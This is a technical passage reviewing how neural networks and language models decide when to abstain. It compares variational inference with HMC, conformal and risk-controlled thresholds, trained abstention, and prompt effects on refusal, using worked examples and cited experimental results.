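An uneven error in the variance affects the ranking term, which is the accuracy of the best selection of questions minus the accuracy of the actual selection at the same coverage. Suppose the exact confidences above are correct and a system may answer two of the three questions. The best choice is A and C, with an expected accuracy of 87.1 per cent. The mean-field fit ranks A and B highest, which gives 84.8 per cent, so the ranking error is 2.3 percentage points.

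The sum of the five terms is only an upper limit on the shortfall, so the terms can't be read as shares of it. If approximation error means the accuracy lost relative to the best possible rule, noise and approximation error already add up to the whole error rate among accepted answers, before ranking error is added. The formula printed for approximation error doesn't measure that loss, because it gives zero for a model that always answers "yes", no matter how often the right answer is "no". The argument about increasing functions doesn't depend on the sum, and the experiments measure the shortfall directly.

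In those experiments, temperature scaling lowered the ECE of three image classifiers on CIFAR-100 but left their shortfall almost unchanged. Ensembles of five networks reduced the shortfall the most, because averaging their predictions can reorder the questions. In a smaller test on the 4-billion-weight version of Gemma 3, Google's open language model, temperature scaling again lowered the ECE without improving the selection of questions, while an ensemble of five LoRA adapters improved both.

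Other factors can cause most of the shortfall. Rabanser and Papernot measured it as the area between the ideal accuracy–coverage curve and the actual one. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the area for the 4-billion-parameter model was 0.107 overall, but 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. Moving to 12 billion parameters reduced the overall area to 0.082. None of these experiments used VI or a posterior sampler, so they show what a better ranking can achieve but not which of the two methods ranks better.

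Rabanser and Papernot's work also suggests a way to look for ranking error without HMC. They trained a small second network to predict, from the classifier's internal features, whether the classifier was wrong. If this network predicts errors better than the confidence score does, the features contain information missing from the score that could improve the ranking. On CIFAR-100, the second network predicted errors much better than ordinary confidence did, with or without temperature scaling, but barely better than the ensemble's confidence. An operator could run the same check on a VI score, though a failed check wouldn't establish that the mean-field assumption was responsible.

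Feng and colleagues, whose attacks defeated both VI and HMC, also compared the two on unaltered images. Their networks had four layers and abstained when the total entropy was too high. They measured accuracy on the images the networks did not refuse, averaged over refusal rates from 0 to 99 per cent. In the second test for each dataset, half of the images came from a different dataset, so any answer to those images was wrong.

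| Test images | HMC | Mean-field VI |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.98% | 99.98% |
| FashionMNIST clothing | 98.99% | 98.98% |
| MNIST, half replaced by clothing | 83.92% | 83.92% |
| FashionMNIST, half replaced by digits | 77.57% | 75.26% |

Half of the answers in the last two rows are bound to be wrong, so even perfect selection would score only about 84 per cent in the third row and 82 per cent in the fourth. Both methods nearly reached that limit in the third row. In the fourth, HMC led by 2.3 points, well above the variation between runs of 0.2 to 0.4 points. The experiment compares VI directly with a sampler on abstention, and its measure covers all refusal rates, so the result depends on the ranking and not on the threshold chosen. But averaging over refusal rates is insensitive when a model is already over 99 per cent accurate, as both were on MNIST, so the first two near-ties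 could conceal a difference in the few errors that get through at a strict threshold.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

An operator who doesn't trust a score's values can still get a guarantee from labelled data. The best-known method, conformal prediction, produces a set of possible answers for each question, with a guarantee on how often the set contains the right one. The literature calls this frequency "coverage", which is different from the share of questions answered.

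The method gives each possible answer a score that is high when the answer seems implausible, such as one minus its probability. The operator computes the score of the right answer to each of a number of labelled questions not used in training. With 99 questions and a target of 90 per cent, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. For a new question, the set contains every answer with a score at or below the cutoff. When the score of the new question's right answer is ranked with the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it falls within the first 90 at least 90 per cent of the time. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the general proof.

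The proof assumes that the labelled and new questions are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, but it assumes nothing about the quality of the score. *Variational Inference with Coverage Guarantees in Simulation-Based Inference* (2023) gives the extreme case of a score that is always 1. Every set then contains every possible answer, so the guarantee holds but the sets are uninformative.

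Exact inference is neither necessary nor sufficient to guarantee that prediction sets contain the right answer at a promised frequency. *SCOPE Before You Sample* (2026) points out that an exact posterior's prediction sets can contain the right answer too rarely or too often if the model is wrong. Its method uses held-out data to guide sampling in part of the weight space and covers the rest with VI. It reuses the held-out data to set the cutoff, so the guarantee holds only asymptotically. In *Utility-Directed Conformal Prediction* (2024), an image classifier with a variational last layer reached the promised frequency only after the researchers added a conformal step.

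A system could refuse to answer unless the set contains a single answer, but the guarantee doesn't limit the error rate on the questions it answers. If the sets miss the right answer for 10 of 100 questions, and 50 of the sets contain a single answer, all 10 misses could be among those 50, which would make the error rate on answered questions 20 per cent.

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, directly control the error rate among answered questions. The operator chooses a maximum error rate α, a tolerated chance of failure δ, and a list of K candidate thresholds. For each threshold, the method counts the accepted labelled questions and the errors among them, then computes an upper confidence limit for the true error rate. It returns the most permissive threshold whose limit is at most α, or no threshold if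 none qualifies. The probability that it returns a threshold whose true error rate exceeds α is at most δ.

The choice of confidence limit can determine whether a threshold is approved. Suppose a threshold accepts 400 labelled questions and 28 of the answers (7 per cent) are wrong. Hoeffding's inequality adds √(ln(1/γ)/(2 × 400)) to the observed error rate, where γ is the chance that the limit is too low. At γ = 0.05, this gives a limit of 13.1 per cent. The Clopper–Pearson limit is the true error rate at which 28 or fewer errors would have a 5 per cent chance of occurring, which is about 9.5 per cent. The threshold therefore meets a 10 per cent target only under the Clopper–Pearson limit. To cover K thresholds at once, the proof sets γ to δ/K, which raises both limits.

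A poor score reduces the number of questions the system can answer but doesn't invalidate the guarantee. If a large labelled set is divided equally between questions like A and questions like B, and the exact confidences are again correct, the error rates are 12.3 per cent for A and 18.0 per cent for B. With the exact score and a target of 15 per cent, the system can answer all the A questions. The mean-field score is 0.873 for every question, so the system must answer all of them or none. Answering all gives an error rate of 15.2 per cent, so the method returns no threshold. An operator who trusted the mean-field confidence would have expected an error rate of 12.7 per cent and answered everything.

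Dong and Shinnou's results with seven language models show a similar drop in the share of questions answered. They sampled ten answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the entropy over the groups as the uncertainty score. They repeated each test on 100 random splits of the data. Qwen2.5 with 14 billion weights was wrong on 16.8 per cent of the questions in CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. The version with 3 billion weights was wrong on 16.3 per cent of those in TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions. With an ideal score, either model could answer 92 or 93 per cent of its questions at a target error rate of 10 per cent among the answers given. With the entropy score and the Clopper–Pearson limit, the first model answered 86.5 per cent and the second 51.7 per cent. Since the error rates were nearly equal, most of the difference probably comes from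 how well the score separated right answers from wrong ones.

The guarantee applies across all calibration sets, including those that return no threshold. For Vicuna 7B on TriviaQA, only one split in 100 produced a threshold for a 5 per cent target, and its error rate was 5.7 per cent. The algorithm in the experiments is also less strict than the theorem, because it tries every observed score as a threshold, uses δ instead of δ/K, and keeps the most permissive threshold that passes. Dong and Shinnou justify this with fixed-sequence testing, which stops at the first failure, but their printed algorithm continues past it.

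### Variational training at a fixed error rate

The strongest evidence that VI can improve abstention in large networks comes from models that answer questions about images. In *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction*, Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ViLT and two sizes of BEiT-3, which choose among 3,129 possible answers. They used the IVON optimiser to fit a posterior to the full models instead of to adapters.

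IVON stores a mean m and a variance v for every weight. A training step goes as follows:

1. Draw the weights θ from the current distribution and compute the minibatch gradient g of the loss.
2. Estimate the curvature of the loss for each weight as g(θ − m)/v, and add the estimate to a running average h.
3. Move m a small step against (ḡ + δm)/(h + δ), where ḡ is a running average of the gradients and δ is here the strength of weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero.
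4. Set v = 1/[λ(h + δ)], where λ is the weight given to the data.

The curvature estimate works because the gradient changes by about k(θ − m) when a weight moves from m to θ, where k is the curvature. Multiplying this change by θ − m and dividing by v gives k on average, since v is the average of (θ − m)². IVON therefore learns the variances from gradients that training already computes. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) reports that IVON matched or outperformed the standard Adam optimiser when training networks such as GPT-2 from scratch, with nearly the same amount of computation.

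Step 4 is the mean-field formula sᵢ² = 1/Λᵢᵢ, because λ(h + δ) is a diagonal entry of the precision matrix Λ. IVON's variances are therefore too small when weights are correlated, for the same reason as in linear regression. If λ equals the number of training examples, the objective is the ordinary ELBO. A larger λ gives a cold posterior.

Wieczorek and colleagues measured how many questions each model could answer while keeping the error rate below a limit. Their tests included the larger BEiT-3 on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs. Dropout and the variational method averaged the outputs of 64 runs of the network for each question.

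| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Answered at 0.5% error | At 1% error | At 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (AdamW) | 78.59% | 0.039 | 21.63% | 32.15% | 63.19% |
| IVON, mean weights only | 78.96% | 0.035 | 25.32% | 35.35% | 64.83% |
| AdamW with dropout | 78.41% | 0.018 | 25.28% | 34.52% | 63.00% |
| Ensemble of three AdamW models | 79.45% | 0.020 | 26.50% | 36.95% | 66.25% |
| IVON with posterior samples | 78.89% | 0.018 | 28.13% | 37.05% | 64.68% |

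Wieczorek and colleagues found that a variational version of BEiT-3, trained with IVON, answered nearly five percentage points more questions than the ordinary version at a 1 per cent error limit, with almost the same accuracy. About two thirds of that gain remained when they used only the mean weights, which carry no posterior spread, so much of the benefit came from better weights. The spread mattered more for the smaller ViLT, where the mean weights supplied less than a third of the gain.

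Dropout and the variational model had the same ECE, but their coverage at the 0.5 per cent limit differed by almost three points. An ECE alone, like those in the adapter benchmarks, therefore doesn't show how many questions a model can safely answer. The three-model ensemble had nearly the same coverage as the variational model at the 1 per cent limit and higher coverage at 5 per cent, but it required three training runs.

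The table somewhat overstates how well every method performs, because Wieczorek and colleagues chose each threshold on the test questions. To avoid this, they chose the threshold for a second measure on separate validation data. In this measure, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 100 and an abstention earns nothing. Per 100 questions, the variational model scored 23.2, dropout 20.7 and ordinary training 17.8. A model that answered every question it could get right and abstained on the rest would have scored about 79, so even the variational model refused many questions it could have answered correctly, or lost points for wrong answers.

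For these results, the variational model decided when to abstain using a score equal to the average probability of the chosen answer minus its standard deviation across the samples. In the two-question example, this score is about 0.84 for A and 0.64 for B under the exact posterior, a much wider gap than the one between the average probabilities. Under the mean-field fit, it is about 0.82 for both. Subtracting the standard deviation thus magnifies the effect of the posterior's spread, whether or not that spread is accurate.

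Compared with the average probability alone, the new score raised the larger BEiT-3's coverage at the 0.5 per cent error limit from 27.1 to 28.1 per cent on VQAv2. On NLVR2, a test of true-or-false statements about pairs of images, coverage rose from 27.6 to 32.9 per cent. The mean-field spread therefore contained some information about which answers were wrong. The score brought no clear benefit at looser error limits or with dropout. In the same NLVR2 test, dropout slightly outperformed the full variational method, with 33.2 per cent coverage.

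Wieczorek and colleagues compared VI with ordinary training, dropout and ensembles but not with a sampler, so we can't tell from their results whether a model using the exact posterior would have answered more questions or fewer. In *Toward Ethical AI Through Bayesian Uncertainty in Neural Question Answering*, Di Sipio (2025) used HMC for question answering, but on a very small scale. He froze DistilBERT, a small language model, and sampled only the roughly 7,000 parameters of a final layer that chose among three answers. The dataset had 30 questions, such as the capital of France. Accuracy rose as the system refused more questions, but the model tended to be overconfident and gave at least one wrong answer with high confidence.

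Di Sipio then tested a fine-tuned BERT model on CommonsenseQA, with two wrong options removed from each question. Here the study used a Laplace approximation over the final layer instead of HMC, and compared it with the single most probable setting of the weights. The Laplace version was slightly more accurate at the same coverage. Neither experiment included VI, and the study did not test HMC and the Laplace approximation on the same questions.

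### Questions unlike those that set the threshold

A distortion that is uniform on familiar questions can become harmful when the questions change. Suppose that all the questions used to set the threshold have an exact variance of 0.1 and a mean-field variance of 0.19. Mean-field VI ranks them in the same order as the exact posterior, and a threshold of 0.846 on its confidence matches an exact threshold of 0.85. The system then receives questions like B, with an exact variance of 1.9 but a mean-field variance that is still 0.19. Matching the exact decisions on these questions would require a threshold of 0.901. At 0.846, the system answers B, which it would refuse if it used the exact posterior, and the operator could not have foreseen this from the labelled data.

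A change in the mix of questions can also break a risk guarantee. When A and B questions are equally common, a system with an error limit of 16 per cent can answer all of them, because the overall error rate is 15.2 per cent. If the share of B questions rises to 80 per cent, the error rate becomes 16.9 per cent. The same happens with the exact score, because the system would still have answered every question. Applying Chow's rule to correct confidences avoids this problem. With a penalty of 0.16 for abstaining, the system refuses B questions however common they are. But an exact posterior doesn't ensure correct confidences on unfamiliar inputs, since HMC handled such inputs poorly in experiments by Izmailov and colleagues.

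Zou and Liu (2024), in *Coverage-Guaranteed Prediction Sets for Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that when new data came from a different domain, standard conformal prediction sets contained the correct answer less often than guaranteed. They proposed a replacement with its own guarantee and tested it on simulated data. Rabanser and Papernot found that the ranking also deteriorates. The shortfall from the ideal classifier grew as they corrupted CIFAR-10 images more heavily, and it was also larger for a cancer detector on images from a different hospital system.

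In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) measured how well uncertainty thresholds for language models transfer between datasets. They tested 19 uncertainty scores, none of which samples a model's weights. For each score, they used 500 labelled questions to find the threshold that should catch a target share of wrong answers, then measured the share of wrong answers it caught on 1,000 TriviaQA questions. The table gives the average difference between the target and actual shares for four of the scores with Llama 3 8B.

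| Score | Threshold set on TriviaQA | Set on other factual questions | Set on school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy over meanings | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| Token probabilities weighted by importance | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.077 |
| Model's own judgement of whether it is right | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| Comparison of internal activations | 0.040 | 0.096 | 0.295 |

The four scores were almost equally reliable when the threshold was set on the same dataset, so a test on familiar questions would not have revealed the differences between them. With a threshold set on mathematics problems, an operator who wanted to catch 80 per cent of wrong answers might catch about 73 per cent with the first score and 50 per cent with the last, if each score's error at that target equalled its average error and reduced the number caught. Across both models tested, 15 of the 19 scores had an average error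 above 0.10 in at least one setting. Bakman and colleagues recommend setting the threshold on data that resemble the questions the system will receive.

Wieczorek and colleagues tested their variational model on mixtures of VQAv2 and AdVQA, a set of harder questions about photographs from the same collection. As the share of AdVQA questions rose to two thirds, the larger BEiT-3 remained better calibrated with IVON than with ordinary training. Its coverage at a 1 per cent error limit fell by about the same number of percentage points with either method, so IVON's lead stayed about the same. To measure coverage, they chose a new threshold for each mixture using its correct answers. The coverage results therefore show that the variational ranking remained useful on harder questions, but not that a threshold set on VQAv2 would have kept the error rate below 1 per cent.

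## What do deployed language models abstain on?

Most signals in research on abstention by large language models, like the scores that Bakman and colleagues tested, measure the outputs or internal activations of a model with one trained set of weights. They don't use a variational approximation, so error from one can't affect them directly. They have other weaknesses, some of which come from the wording of a prompt alone.

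### Signals from one set of weights

The signal that requires the least computation is the probability the model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) in its own answer. The usual score is the mean of the logarithms of these probabilities. For three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the score is −0.34, which corresponds to a geometric mean of 0.71. Like the probability of any string of words, this score mixes uncertainty about the wording with uncertainty about the answer.

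A second group of signals comes from asking the model about its own answer. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to the option meaning "yes" when shown the answer and asked whether it is correct. Stated confidence is the number the model writes when asked how confident it is. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that the stated confidence of small open models was nearly always close to the maximum, which leaves little variation for separating answers with a threshold.

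Training can improve a model's stated confidence, but the choice of reward matters. One approach rewards calibration by subtracting the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, reward the ranking of answers instead. They sort a batch of answers by confidence, then add a reward for each right answer and subtract one for each wrong answer, using larger amounts for more confident answers. In a batch of four, the amounts from least to most confident are 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08, so the penalty for a mistake is about eight times as large at the top as at the bottom. They report a better trade-off between risk and coverage than training for accuracy or calibration gave. Moon trained one model towards calibrated confidence without a ranking reward, and two of the three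 resulting adapters stated 29 per cent confidence for about 99 per cent of their answers. This made the model less overconfident, but its stated confidence was nearly useless for choosing which questions to refuse.

A system can abstain when a model's repeated answers disagree, which can be measured without access to the model's internals. *When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 130 prompts with four commercial models. It asked each question five times with random sampling, extracted the final answers, and abstained if their entropy exceeded a threshold. The area under the ROC curve, here the chance that a wrong answer has higher entropy than a right one, ranged from 0.64 for GPT-4o to 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It was 0.96 on tasks such as producing a list in a required format, but 0.66 on multiple-choice questions.

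Five samples give a coarse measurement. If a model gives one answer with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2, all five samples agree about a third of the time, which gives an entropy of zero. The score also depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the output probabilities. Arana and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, which changes single-token probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.88 and 0.12.

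Semantic entropy adapts the same idea to free text by grouping answers with the same meaning. Suppose that five samples about Marie Curie's birthplace are "Warsaw", "She was born in Warsaw", "Warsaw, Poland", "Kraków" and "Curie came from Warsaw". As strings they are all different, so their entropy is 2.32 bits, the maximum for five samples. The clustering step compares the answers in pairs, usually with another language model, and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. This produces one group of four and one of one:

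−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.72 bits

Arana and colleagues found no measurable advantage for semantic entropy over plain disagreement, but this result doesn't apply to free text. The answers they studied were numbers, option letters, or passes and failures on a rule. They grouped these answers by exact match, which made the two scores practically the same.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether an answer is right. It adds almost no computation when the model runs, but someone has to label a set of answers as right or wrong to train it.

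### What repeated sampling measures

The predictive distribution averages over the posterior p(w | D). A deployed model has a single setting of the weights, ŵ, which amounts to replacing the posterior with a spike at that point:

∫ p(y | x, w) δ(w − ŵ) dw = p(y | x, ŵ)

Sampling many answers estimates p(y | x, ŵ), the distribution of answers under the fixed weights ŵ. With more samples, the entropy of the answers converges to the entropy of this distribution, but the mutual information between the answer and the weights is still zero because the weights don't vary. Semantic entropy is computed from the same distribution, after adding up the probabilities of strings with the same meaning. Token probabilities, P(True) and probes are also functions of the question, the answer and ŵ.

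Suppose the training data leave two settings of the weights equally plausible, one that answers "yes" to a question with probability 0.98 and one that does so with probability 0.02. Averaging over both gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, so the exact predictive distribution has an entropy of 1 bit. If the deployed model has the first setting, however, about 98 of every 100 samples will be "yes", and the entropy will be 0.14 bits. A mean-field approximation that covered only the first setting would underestimate the uncertainty in the same way, but the deployed model uses a single setting of the weights and involves no approximation of the posterior.

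Output sampling can still reveal a lack of knowledge. A model that never learned an obscure person's birthday may spread its probability over many dates, because that is the best prediction it can make from its training text. The entropy identity would count this spread as aleatoric because it exists within one setting of the weights, even though a biography would remove it. Arana and colleagues describe disagreement between answers as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. That is reasonable if "epistemic" has its everyday sense of not knowing, but this disagreement is not the same as the mutual information computed from a weight posterior.

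### Training a model to abstain

Developers can also train the model to abstain. An early method, R-Tuning, finds training questions the model can't answer and fine-tunes it to answer them with "I don't know". TruthRL uses reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, asked whether such training improves the decision to abstain or just the answers. They compared methods at the same coverage c and split the selective risk into three parts:

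r(c) = r₀/c − G_ans − [(1 − c)/c] G_dis

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate, G_ans is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number given, and G_dis is the share of abstentions that fall on questions the original model got wrong. If the original model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong and the trained model abstains on 300, including 240 of those 400, then 160 errors remain among 700 answers, a risk of 22.9 per cent. If training also corrects a net 35 answers, the risk falls to 17.9 per cent.

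The study covered three models of 7 to 8 billion weights and three sets of factual questions. On average, 84.3 per cent of TruthRL's abstentions were on questions that the original model got wrong. The figure was 84.6 per cent for a threshold on semantic entropy, without any training, and 59.5 per cent for a threshold on token probabilities. TruthRL's remaining advantage over semantic entropy came from better answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the models for accuracy alone and applied a threshold afterwards. The table gives the average selective risk when every method in a row has the same coverage as the trained method named first.

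| Trained method | Its own risk | Semantic entropy, original model | Probe, original model | Semantic entropy after accuracy training | Probe after accuracy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 28.98% | 23.61% | 24.77% | 22.83% | 20.86% |
| TruthRL | 26.93% | 31.29% | 31.46% | 27.39% | 26.04% |
| UCPO | 31.96% | 24.63% | 26.14% | 25.53% | 22.55% |

UCPO is a newer reinforcement-learning method whose rewards change during training. The probe after accuracy training had the lowest average risk in every row, but its lead over TruthRL came from one model, Qwen3 8B, where it was about five percentage points better. It was slightly worse on the other two models. In one of those, Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy training often weakened the unsupervised signals, while a probe refitted to the new activations was less affected.

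A threshold also lets an operator change the coverage later, which is hard with trained abstention. Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for abstaining. A model that maximised its expected reward would answer when its chance of being right exceeded 25, 50 and 75 per cent respectively. Coverage should therefore have changed considerably, but in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset it varied by less than five percentage points.

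### Following a stated threshold

Kalai and colleagues proposed stating the scoring rule in the prompt so that grading no longer rewards guessing. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds t. This is Chow's rule with a penalty of 1 − t for abstaining. They tested four frontier models, which abstained more often as t rose. At t = 0.75 and 0.9, though, each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

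Moon examined how smaller models respond to such a rule, using short factual questions and 12 checkpoints from the training of four open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. One version of the prompt stated only the rule, and another also told the model to reply with an answer or "I abstain". The table shows the percentage of questions on which models abstained.

| Model | Rule only, t = 0.5 | Rule only, t = 0.9 | With "I abstain" line, t = 0.5 | With "I abstain" line, t = 0.9 |
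|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 80 | 68 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8 | 3 | 82 | 78 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 5 | 5 | 95 | 94 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 12 | 8 | 92 | 94 |
| Mean of the 12 checkpoints | 24 | 19 | 93 | 92 |
| Qwen3 14B | 19 | 19 | 63 | 66 |
| Phi-4 14B | 17 | 14 | 38 | 41 |

The extra line changed abstention far more than the threshold, which had almost no effect. At t = 0.75, adding the line raised average abstention from 20 to 91 per cent. A stricter threshold could not raise rates much once they were above 90 per cent, but Qwen3 and Phi-4 had much lower rates and those barely changed either. Without the line, a stricter threshold made the 12 checkpoints abstain less. Some refused a question at one threshold and answered it at a stricter one, which can't happen if a model compares a fixed confidence with t.

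The models might have had no usable estimate of their chance of being right, so Moon supplied one. Moon showed each model its own answer and the probability that it was correct, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. Moon scored how the models responded to the threshold t, where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring t. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.04. Qwen3 14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31, but neither changed its abstention much with t when judging its own answers without the supplied probability.

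Moon also applied the threshold outside the model, to P(True) values recalibrated on labelled questions. This system answered 46 per cent of questions with 71 per cent accuracy at t = 0.5, 17 per cent with 82 per cent accuracy at t = 0.75, and 4 per cent with 89 per cent accuracy at t = 0.9. It clearly beat the "I abstain" prompt at t = 0.5, but the difference was small at the stricter settings. After recalibration on one set of trivia questions, the system did worse than the prompt on another set at t = 0.75, a transfer problem that Bakman and colleagues also found.

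Fine-tuning OLMo 3 to follow thresholds didn't solve the problem. Moon trained it on the rule with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, and it then answered 31 per cent of questions at 0.5 but only 17 per cent at the more lenient 0.3. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share it answered at 0.75 from 1 per cent to more than 93 per cent. Training at four thresholds made the model respond more steadily to changes in the threshold, but the same instruction still made it answer almost everything.

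These models were small, and the frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the threshold in the right direction. Still, the results show that a model can abstain often without comparing its uncertainty with a threshold.

### An extra option can be enough

*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* reports a similar effect in the commercial models DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The researchers gave them 1,000 logic problems whose answer was "true" or "false", then repeated the test with "Unknown" as a third option. The models chose "Unknown" 34.5 per cent of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Results on ordinary multiple-choice questions changed little.

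The wording of the abstention option hardly mattered. When the researchers replaced "Unknown" with "Cerulean" or "Triangular", the models chose the random word nearly as often, and one wrote that it was using "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. The abstentions were also too consistent to be random noise. Where a model had abstained once, it abstained in all three repeat runs 66 per cent of the time.

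The paper's main evidence that the models could have answered these questions is that they got about 66 per cent right once the option was gone. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the models would get this score if they knew about a third of the answers and guessed the rest. Under Chow's rule with c = 0.2, a model that is 66 per cent likely to be right should abstain. The result shows that the models refused some questions they could solve, but many refusals may have reflected real uncertainty. The models did choose "Unknown" much more often when it was the correct answer.

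The models' reasoning provides more direct evidence. According to a separate classifier, the reasoning had reached the right label before 40.6 per cent of these abstentions. In tests on open models, instruction tuning (training on examples of good responses) increased the effect, though the gap between tuned and untuned models mostly disappeared at the largest sizes.

### How a model commits to an answer

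In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the network that determine whether it answers. They took the score of the most likely first token of an ordinary answer and subtracted the score of the most likely first token of a refusal, such as "I don't know". The sign of this margin matched whether the model went on to answer or refuse in 97.6 per cent of cases. They measured the margin in ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights, on three sets of answerable and unanswerable questions.

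The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models had some information about which ones they couldn't answer. But on 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions, the margin still favoured answering.

To find the components responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to every attention head, which moves information between tokens, and to every feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. They tuned the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then repeated the tuning twice, once with pressure to open all the gates and once with pressure to close them. The components whose gates resisted the pressure formed the circuit, which contained a median of 5.2 per cent of all components. Those that promoted answering tended to lie in earlier layers than those that promoted abstaining, so the push towards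 abstention often came too late to reverse the margin.

Some of the experiments behind this account don't fit it neatly. Removing the components that favour answering should make a model abstain more, but it mostly turned abstentions into answers. Nguyen and colleagues think this is because these components also carry much of the information that separates the two kinds of question.

A small classifier that used the circuit's activations made the right decision on 81.4 per cent of questions, compared with 69.2 per cent for the model's own margin. It also cut wrongful abstentions from 32.0 to 12.7 per cent of answerable questions. An existing probe that used the full activations reached 79.2 per cent, so most of the improvement did not require locating the circuit. Semantic entropy did little better than chance at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, with an average area under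 the ROC curve of 0.53, possibly because a model that refuses in every sample has zero semantic entropy, as does one that gives the same answer in every sample.

The study covers only questions that have no answer or lack the necessary information. It doesn't test whether the circuit responds when a model would give a wrong answer to an ordinary question.

### Sampling prompts instead of weights

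Two methods apply Bayesian inference to a model without changing its weights. *Textual Bayes* (Ross, Vouitsis and colleagues, 2025) treats the prompt as the unknown quantity. The user describes what a good prompt should contain, and a language model turns the description into a prior over prompts θ. The likelihood is the probability that the model, given θ, assigns to the right answers in a small training set D. The prior and likelihood together define a posterior over prompts, p(θ | D).

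HMC can't sample from this posterior because text has no slope to follow. Ross and colleagues use the more general Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, of which HMC is a special case. A language model proposes a revised prompt θ′, and the algorithm accepts it with probability

min{1, [p(D | θ′) p(θ′) q(θ | θ′)] / [p(D | θ) p(θ) q(θ′ | θ)]}

where q(θ′ | θ) is the probability of proposing θ′ from θ. Suppose the new prompt makes the data three times as likely but is half as likely under the prior. If the language model is also four times as likely to propose this revision as the reverse one, the acceptance probability is 3 × ½ × ¼, or 37.5 per cent. The last factor corrects for the habits of the model that writes the proposals.

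Ross and colleagues tested abstention with questions about scientific papers, which they made unanswerable by removing the text or replacing it with an unrelated passage. They sampled ten answers to each question and used the frequency of an answer as the confidence in it. The table shows the area under the ROC curve for distinguishing answerable from unanswerable questions, with standard errors over ten runs.

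| Method | No text | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed prompt | 75.6 ± 1.1% | 67.4 ± 0.9% |
| Prompt after optimisation | 66.6 ± 2.1% | 67.4 ± 0.9% |
| Reworded system prompts | 76.6 ± 1.7% | 69.9 ± 1.3% |
| Textual Bayes | 77.9 ± 1.2% | 71.7 ± 0.9% |

Textual Bayes did best, but its lead over rewording the prompt was only about one standard error. It was better calibrated than the alternatives on two of three datasets. Optimising a single prompt made abstention worse when the text was missing, so a prompt that suits the training questions isn't necessarily good for recognising unanswerable ones.

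The sampler avoids the original mean-field error because it doesn't force the posterior into a family of independent distributions, but the spread can still be wrong. A chain that explores only prompts similar to its starting point will understate the spread, as a short HMC run does. Ross and colleagues also estimate the likelihood from batches of data, which makes the accept-or-reject step inexact, and allow a temperature below 1, which deliberately narrows the posterior. For closed models, they may have to estimate the likelihood with a different, open model. Even a perfect sample would cover only uncertainty about how to prompt the model, since every prompt runs on the same ŵ.

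### Inferring the task from examples

The second method applies to in-context learning, where the model infers a task from labelled examples in the prompt. In *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (Jayasekera, Si and colleagues, 2025), the unknown θ is the rule that connects questions to answers. If the order of the examples doesn't affect the predictions, de Finetti's theorem implies that the predictions match those of some Bayesian model with such a θ, although nobody can write θ down or sample it.

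The method estimates epistemic uncertainty by measuring how much a further example would reduce the uncertainty of the prediction. It adds an auxiliary question Z to the prompt, has the model generate possible answers U, and averages the entropy of the original prediction over those answers. This average can't be lower than the true aleatoric uncertainty, because one extra example rarely removes all doubt about θ. The method therefore searches for the Z that gives the lowest average. Subtracting that average from the total entropy gives an estimate of epistemic uncertainty that can't exceed the true value.

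For example, if two rules are equally plausible and one gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, the total entropy is 1 bit, of which 0.47 bits are aleatoric and 0.53 epistemic. Suppose the auxiliary question repeats the original. If the model answers "yes", the first rule becomes 90 per cent likely and the probability of another "yes" rises to 0.82, with an entropy of 0.68 bits. By symmetry, "no" gives the same entropy. The epistemic estimate is therefore 0.32 bits, well below the true 0.53. Two auxiliary answers would raise it to 0.41, but the method uses only one to save computation.

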